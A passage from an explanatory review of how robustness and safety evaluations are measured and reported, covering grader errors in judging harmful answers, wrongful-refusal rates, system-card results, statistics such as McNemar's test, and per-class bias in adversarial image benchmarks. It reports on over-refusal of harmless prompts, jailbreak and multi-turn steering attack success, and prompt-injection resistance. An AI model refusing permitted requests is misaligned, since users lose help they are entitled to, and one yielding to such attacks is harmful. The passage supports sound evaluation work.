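An evaluator who knows $t$ and $f$ for each model can recover the true rate by subtracting $f$ from the measured rate and dividing by $t-f$. The grader's overall accuracy alone is not enough for this correction. In one published test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the choice of grader changed which of two models had the higher success rate. The rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a grader based on ChatGPT.

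*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of graders against human judgement here, with 6,642 labelled answers from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used graders did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. For the same kind of plain request, one grader correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

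People labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, so these figures don't mean that graders are wrong about half of all answers. By the study's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful, so a flag is weak evidence of harm. The study swaps the percentages it prints beside those counts.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, the model will seem to have failed on 63% of prompts within 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that generates up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged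 answers that were really harmful. This correction removes false alarms but does not add the harmful answers that the grader missed.

Harmful answers that a grader misses can matter too. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changing the style of the answers raised a grader's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Using several graders does not solve the problem, because those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong.

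Recognizing a refusal seems easier than judging harm. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), two graders from different developers agreed on 95.2% of the answers that both graded, although one failed to grade some answers for safety reasons. This agreement suggests that graders measure wrongful refusals more consistently than attack success, though it does not prove that the two graders were right.

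### Results by prompt and category

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model changes its response to the same harmful prompt. He sent 876 plain requests from two older benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four levels of randomness, and a grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

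| Model | Share of answers that were refusals | Prompts with more than one label | Prompts with fewer than 16 of 20 labels alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

Qwen 3 refuses far more often than Llama 3.1, but the two change their responses on almost the same share of prompts. Gemma and Llama have similar refusal rates, yet Gemma is more consistent. Even with randomness switched off, labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of small computational differences and partly because of the grader.

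The results also varied by type of harm. Larsen found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable by the criterion in the last column, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models complied fully in 45.9% of attempts on the copyright requests, which make up an eighth of the prompts but contribute 5.9 percentage points to the overall compliance rate. A benchmark with fewer copyright requests would therefore make the same models look safer. Larsen assigned the categories by searching for keywords, so they are approximate.

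Wrongful refusals vary just as much between benchmarks and tasks. Before additional safety training, the original model in *UpSafe°C* fully refused 26.2% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench but only 2.9% of those from MORBench, a similar benchmark. The average, 14.6%, is far from both results. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports such an average for two benchmarks, with 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. If the benchmarks have equal weight, each XSTest prompt counts about 4.5 times as much as an OR-Bench prompt.

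Wrongful refusals also depend on the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B wrongly refused 74.3% of prompts in a task about offensive language when the wording did not press it to answer. Wrongful refusals were less of a problem when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

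### Results in developers' system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for both harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response, then the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. "API" is the developers' interface without added instructions, and Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product, which adds safety instructions.

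| Area | Opus 4.8, API | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 97.46% / 0.35% | 96.34% / 0.09% | 98.54% / 0.47% |
| Child safety | 100% / 0.44% | 100% / 0.15% | 100% / 0.19% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% / 0.23% | 99.28% / 0.09% | 100% / 0.45% |
| Disordered eating | 97.70% / 0.09% | 96.89% / 0.01% | 99.67% / 0.07% |

On the API, Opus 5 gives harmful answers to about 112 more of every 10,000 harmful requests than Opus 4.8 does, and wrongly refuses 26 fewer of every 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic traces the increase in harmful answers mainly to requests about illegal substances and disordered eating. Results for child safety and self-harm did not get worse, which the overall rate alone would not show.

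Compared with the API, Claude.ai prevents 220 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and adds 38 wrongful refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If both errors are equally bad, Claude.ai is better when more than about 15% of these sensitive requests are harmful. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, that threshold falls to about 2%. The added instructions may not explain the whole difference, because the Claude.ai results include only answers the model gave after extended reasoning, while the API results also include answers without extended reasoning.

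These tests use single requests rather than attacks. Anthropic also tests conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. On the API, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 86% of such conversations about child safety and 69% of those about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic warns against comparing these scores across categories, because each has its own grading rules. The lower score therefore doesn't establish that self-harm is a weaker category in the way that cats are a weaker class in CIFAR-10. Comparing models within one category avoids this problem. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 scored 61%, compared with 69% for Opus 5.

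OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on harmful requests and wrongful refusals together, and OpenAI finds that Astra improves on its predecessors in both. However, some of the tests favour Astra, because OpenAI built its main set of difficult prompts around cases that its existing models handled poorly and designed a set of attack prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use and that older models' lower scores on the attack prompts are expected.

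A benchmark made only of an old model's failures can measure gains but not losses. Suppose an old model handles 900 of 1,000 prompts safely. A new model fixes 60 of the 100 failures but fails on 60 prompts that the old model handled safely. Both models are safe on 90% of the prompts, but on a benchmark of the 100 old failures, the score would rise from 0% to 60%.

One of OpenAI's tests accounts for repeated attempts by counting a success only if the model withstands all $n$ attacks. OpenAI's prompt injection test, in which instructions hidden in outside content are meant to redirect the model, instead reports an average per query. That average rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Over 100 independent attempts on each task, a model with the new average would withstand all of them on about 81% of tasks if every task carried the same risk, but on 99.79% if all the failures came from a few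 tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

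## How much data does each comparison need, and what should be reported?

Every measured accuracy comes from a limited number of test inputs, and a new sample from the same source would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independently drawn inputs, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The RobustBench leader has 73.71% robust accuracy on 10,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points and a 95% margin of 0.86 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

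The standard error is largest at an accuracy of 50%, which the next table assumes.

| Accuracy measured on | Images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| RobustBench's ImageNet subset | 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 |
| One class in the full ImageNet validation set | 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 |
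| One class in RobustBench's ImageNet subset | about 5 | 22 points | too few images |

RobustBench tests ImageNet models on a subset of the 50,000 validation images because strong attacks are slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one GPU to run AutoAttack on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, and ImageNet's images are larger. They drew 5,000 validation images at random, fixed the selection and published the image IDs. This sample is large enough to measure overall accuracy but not accuracy on single classes, because a random draw of this size leaves about five of the 1,000 classes with no images. Scionis and colleagues tested their ImageNet models on 1,000 images, or about one per class, so a class's measured accuracy would usually be 0% or 100%.

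The formula accounts only for the choice of test images. Randomness in the attack matters much less. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. Different versions of the image-processing software changed clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset by up to 0.16 points, or eight images. A weak attack can cause a much larger error. Schwinn and colleagues' improved loss lowered the measured robust accuracy of Rice's model by 1.64 points, more than three standard errors on CIFAR-10. Testing more images with the old loss would not have revealed this error.

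The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. For corruptions such as fog and blur, RobustBench tests 75 versions of each ImageNet picture in its subset. The resulting 375,000 pictures show only 5,000 scenes. Repeated answers from a language model raise the same issue. Suppose an evaluator sends each of 100 harmful prompts 20 times and gets a harmful answer in 20% of attempts. If the 2,000 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If each prompt always gives the same result, the standard error is 4 percentage points, because there are only 100 independent observations.

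Estimates from small groups of prompts are just as uncertain. Larsen found no unstable prompts among 15 about self-harm. Even if 18% of all such prompts were unstable, about one in twenty samples of 15 would contain none.

### McNemar's test for two models

Two models tested on the same images face the same mixture of easy and hard ones, so part of the sampling error cancels when we compare them. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, takes advantage of this by using only the inputs on which the models differ. In the invented transition table from earlier, model B gains robustness on 80 of 1,000 inputs and loses it on 60. If the two models were equally robust overall, each of these 140 differences would be like a coin toss. For $g$ gains and $l$ losses, the test statistic is

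$$z=\frac{g-l}{\sqrt{g+l}}=\frac{80-60}{\sqrt{140}}\approx1.69.$$

Equally robust models would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.09. An exact calculation, which treats each difference as a coin toss, gives 0.11 and is better when there are few differences. Someone who knew only the two averages, 60% and 62%, would have to treat them as independent and would get a p-value of 0.36. The standard error of the two-point difference is 1.2 points in the paired analysis and 2.2 points in the independent one.

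Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the paired test needs much less data to reach significance. If model B really is two points better and the models differ on 14% of inputs, an evaluator needs about 2,700 shared inputs for an 80% chance of a significant result. With a separate test set for each model, the evaluator would need about 9,300 inputs per model.

Here is the test applied to Angioni and colleagues' four model replacements, which they measured on 2,000 images.

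| Old model | New model | Images lost | Images gained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Hendrycks | 126 | 144 | 0.27 |
| Rade | Hendrycks | 109 | 114 | 0.74 |
| Hendrycks | Carmon | 99 | 178 | below 0.001 |
| Engstrom | Carmon | 65 | 214 | below 0.001 |

Carmon's model is clearly more robust to this attack than Hendrycks's or Engstrom's. The results don't show whether Hendrycks's model is better than Rice's or Rade's. A high p-value does not prove that two models are equal, since a larger test set might reveal a difference.

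The models in these four pairs differ on 11% to 14% of the images. At that rate, a lead on the full CIFAR-10 test set must be at least about 0.7 points to be significant. In the ranking in Croce and colleagues' paper, the models in places 28 to 33 have between 53.08% and 53.74% robust accuracy, so their order means little.

Sometimes the averages alone are enough to show that a lead is significant. A lead of $d$ images is significant if the models differ on no more than $(d/1.96)^2$ images. The current RobustBench leader is 212 images ahead of third place, and the two can differ on at most 5,470 images, so this lead is significant however their failures overlap. Its lead of 61 images over second place is significant only if the two models differ on no more than 968 images. This is probably the case, because the second model is the leader with MeanSparse added. But the two models' averages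 come from different attacks, and no statistical test can correct for a difference in attack strength.

McNemar's test compares two trained models. It can't show whether one training method is better than another, because retraining the same network from different random starting values also changes the results. Comparing methods requires several training runs of each, with the run as the unit of comparison.

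The sample size for a claim about datasets in general is the number of datasets, however many images each contains. If a method wins on all three datasets tested, the two-sided p-value is 0.25, because one of two equally good methods would win all three a quarter of the time. Six wins out of six give 0.03. Croce and Hein compared attacks across 43 models, which is a better basis for a general claim. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples than the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the models. The p-value would be below 0.01 if the models were independent, but several came from the same research groups.

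### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

The lowest of several measured class accuracies is usually too low, because the lowest-scoring class tends to be one whose test images happened to be unusually hard for the model. If a model's true robust accuracy is 50% on every class, the lowest measured accuracy will usually be below 50%.

| Classes | Images per class | Expected lowest accuracy | Expected range |
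|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 47.6% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 27% | about 46 points |

The second row matches the full ImageNet validation set in size. At that size, a model with no weak classes would still seem to have a class gap of 46 points. With only five images per class, about 31 of the 1,000 classes would have a measured accuracy of 0%, and another 31 would have 100%.

The bias is small when one class is clearly the weakest. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy is 17.3% on cats and 25.3% on deer, the next-worst class. That 8-point gap is more than four times its standard error of 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why cats came last. Tian and colleagues measured a half-point difference between cats and birds with the Carlini-Wagner attack, but that difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, so either class could be the weaker one.

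Tian and colleagues also reported a gap of 78 points between the best and worst ImageNet classes. If they used all 50 validation images per class, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 46 points, so there must be real differences between classes. But the true gap is probably smaller than 78 points.

The variance between classes is easier to correct than the range, because an evaluator can subtract the variance due to sampling. In Xu and colleagues' model, the ten robust accuracies have a variance of about 270 squared points. The average squared standard error is only about 2, so nearly all of the variance reflects real differences between classes. With 50 images per class, sampling can add as much as 50 squared points. Croce and colleagues used a related measure, the standard deviation across classes divided by the mean, and found that it generally falls as robust accuracy rises.

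Evaluators can also choose the worst class on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. With CIFAR-10, they could use 500 test images per class to find the worst class and report its accuracy on its other 500. That accuracy has no downward bias, but the smaller sample raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Evaluators can also pick the wrong class, and the reported accuracy will then tend to be higher than that of the true worst class.

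For very low accuracies, the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors breaks down. CFA's worst class on CIFAR-100 had two robustly correct images out of 100, and the usual formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. A Wilson interval avoids impossible values. It contains every possible true accuracy $a$ for which the measured accuracy $\hat a$ satisfies

$$|\hat a-a|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

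For two images out of 100, this gives 0.6% to 7.0%. An improvement from 1% to 2% on such a class is well within sampling error. The 0.9-point lead of worst-class training over cost-sensitive learning on the ResNet-18's worst CIFAR-10 class is too, since each of the two accuracies has a standard error of more than 1.4 points.

The lowest class score in GF-Score has the same bias, although a generative model can supply as many images per class as the evaluator has time to test.

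### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who compares two models on each of ten classes runs ten tests. If the models are equally good on every class, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With 1,000 classes, we would expect about 50 such p-values.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose a new model correctly classifies 40 cat images that the old model got wrong, and misclassifies 20 that the old model got right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.01, which is significant at the 0.05 level if the evaluator planned from the start to test only cats. If the evaluator looked at all ten classes and then picked out cats, the threshold is 0.005 and the result is not significant. Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of any false positive to the same level. It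 compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

With 1,000 classes, Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00005 would hide most real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of the reported differences to at most 5% when the tests are independent. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest rank $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the $k$ differences with the smallest p-values.

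The same correction applies to intervals. For ten class intervals to all contain their true values with 95% probability, the evaluator widens each from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard errors. For a class with 30.1% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, the interval grows from about ±2.8 to ±4.1 points.

### Looking at single images

A statistical test can show that a model has become worse on cats, but an evaluator has to look at the images to find out what the lost cats have in common. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ATVis*, built a tool for this. It shows adversarial training at three levels:

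- For the whole model, ATVis plots clean and robust accuracy after every epoch, with perturbation stability as an additional measure.
- For clusters, it draws a map that places images close together if the network gives them similar internal features.
- For single images, it tracks the estimated distance to the decision boundary, the number of PGD steps needed for a misclassification, and how often the predicted label changed during training.

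In the first of two case studies, an expert used ATVis on CIFAR-10 to study why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The expert noticed a jump in accuracy around epoch 100 and selected a picture of a frog from a region of the map where several classes mixed. Over the next three epochs, the frog and most of its neighbours moved away from the boundary, but one neighbour crossed it, so the model misclassified that picture even without an attack. The picture kept crossing back and forth during adversarial training, but not during ordinary training. The expert suspected that adversarial training had protected the surrounding images by moving the boundary past this one.

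The second expert sorted images by the number of PGD steps and found many cats that the model misclassified throughout training. One was a poor picture that a person could hardly recognize. A nearby picture showed a cat clearly, and the ordinary model almost always classified it correctly, but the adversarially trained model did not. The expert found a third misclassified cat near the second, concluded that such images cluster, and suggested giving them a different weight in training.

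Both explanations are plausible, but neither case study tests them. ATVis lists the ten nearest images of the same class for each picture. If the model misclassified 10% of all cats, ten cats chosen at random would include at least one misclassified cat 65% of the time. To show clustering, researchers would need to count misclassified neighbours and find that misclassified cats have more of them than other cats do. Someone who browses 50,000 images over a hundred epochs also makes so many comparisons that they will find some striking patterns by chance. Training a new model without the surrounding images could test the first expert's idea, much as Tian and colleagues removed dogs to see whether cats recovered.

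Several images in the case studies have index numbers above 10,000, so they must come from the training set. They show how the network fitted its training images, but not necessarily how it behaves on new ones.

ATVis measures robust accuracy with only ten PGD steps at 8/255. The first expert saw most images move beyond the attack's reach and called them absolutely robust at that attack strength, but a stronger attack might still break them. Two of the three experts who reviewed the tool asked for adjustable attack settings and more kinds of attack. The two experts who did the case studies had also helped define the tool's requirements, so their approval is weak evidence that it would help others.

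*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents AdvEx, a similar tool for teaching. A student changes the size of the perturbation with a slider and sees how it affects two models' accuracies, maps of their features and the predictions for a chosen image. In a study with 12 people who knew some machine learning but little about attacks, the average score on the questions that AdvEx covers rose from 50% before they used it to 93.33% afterwards. These figures leave out two people who did badly on basic questions before the session; with them included, the average rose from 51.67% to 90%.

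The improvement is too large to be chance, but the study had no comparison group. The participants also read explanatory text and had already seen some of the questions in the first quiz. They might have learned as much from a good textbook chapter. The study covered only a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a defence with single-step attacks alone.

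In separate interviews with seven experts, You and colleagues learned that AdvEx made it hard to tell images misclassified before the attack from those misclassified because of it. In a transition table, these are the wrong and fragile instances, respectively. The researchers suggest marking the two groups with different shapes. AdvEx also identifies classes by colour, which limits it to about 12 classes at a time.

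### A reporting procedure

The steps below are ordered so that evaluators make the decisions that could bias a comparison before they know the results. Most of the advice on attacks comes from Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following any checklist mechanically.

1. Fix the threat model. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes, and use the same ones for every model. Without these limits, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness.
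2. Choose the test inputs, classes and datasets, and say which comparison matters most. Calculate how small a difference the test set can detect. If the main question concerns single ImageNet classes, 5,000 images are not enough.
3. Attack each model separately with several different attacks, including one adapted to its defence. Check that larger perturbations never make an attack less successful. If the attacker may change every pixel value by 0.5, any image can be turned solid grey, so accuracy above guessing means that the attack is faulty.
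4. Double the number of attack steps and see whether more inputs fail. If they do, the first attack was too short. If they don't, the attack may still be stuck, so changing the step size or the loss is a useful second check.
5. Compare the attacks input by input. An attack that uses gradients should rarely fail where one without gradients succeeds. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.
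6. Record the worst result for each input across all attacks. This avoids reports in which model A is better against one attack and model B against another, which Carlini and colleagues consider useless for ranking defences, especially if one attack is weak.
7. Report clean and robust accuracy with intervals, then the transition table and McNemar's test.
8. Report every class and dataset separately, with corrections for the number of comparisons. Choose the worst class on separate data, or say that its accuracy is biased downwards.
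9. Release the results for each input, together with the code, the software versions, the attack settings and the exact model tested.

Releasing the model saves others much work. Carlini and colleagues mention a review of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Releasing per-input results saves even more work, because others can then build a transition table for any two models without running an attack. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues likewise asked researchers in AI evaluation generally to publish results for individual test instances as well as averages.

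Croce and colleagues describe RobustBench as providing public code, fixed image IDs, downloadable models and a breakdown of accuracy by type and severity of corruption. They do not describe a public record of which images each model still classifies correctly under attack. Anyone who wants that record has to run AutoAttack again, which is possible only for available models. At the time of the paper, 39 of the 63 CIFAR-10 models ranked for $\ell_\infty$ changes were available. Testing those 39 on a single GPU would take about 19 days, at 11.8 hours each. A file with the state of all 10,000 images under one model would need only 2.5 kilobytes.

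A fuller record would also include the label the model gave under each attack, the size of the smallest successful perturbation, and the attacked image. Readers could then build confusion matrices from the labels, plot a robustness curve from the perturbation sizes, and verify the failures from the images.

Developers could tune new models to the failures listed in public records. This adds little risk for CIFAR-10, because its test images and labels have been public for years. Publishing records is riskier for language model benchmarks, which may depend on secret prompts or contain dangerous requests. In those cases, the evaluator can keep the prompts private and publish results under random ID numbers. As long as each prompt has the same ID for every model, others can still count gains and losses and run McNemar's test.
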